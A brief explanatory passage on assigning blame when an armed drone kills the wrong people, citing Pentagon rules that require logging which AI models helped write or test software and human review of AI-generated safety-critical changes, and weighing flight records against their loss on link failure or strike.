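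When a drone kills the wrong people, its owner has a reason to blame a hacker and the enemy has a reason to blame the software. Good records would help investigators decide which was responsible. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon guidance in force since 8 September 2026 requires teams to record the AI models and versions they use to write or test software, and requires a person to review AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. This helps to trace a programming fault. A flight record of positions, orders received and targets considered would help to identify interference, and at one kilobyte a second it would take up only 3.6 megabytes an hour. However, the ground station's copy ends when the link fails, and an armed drone usually destroys its own copy when it strikes.
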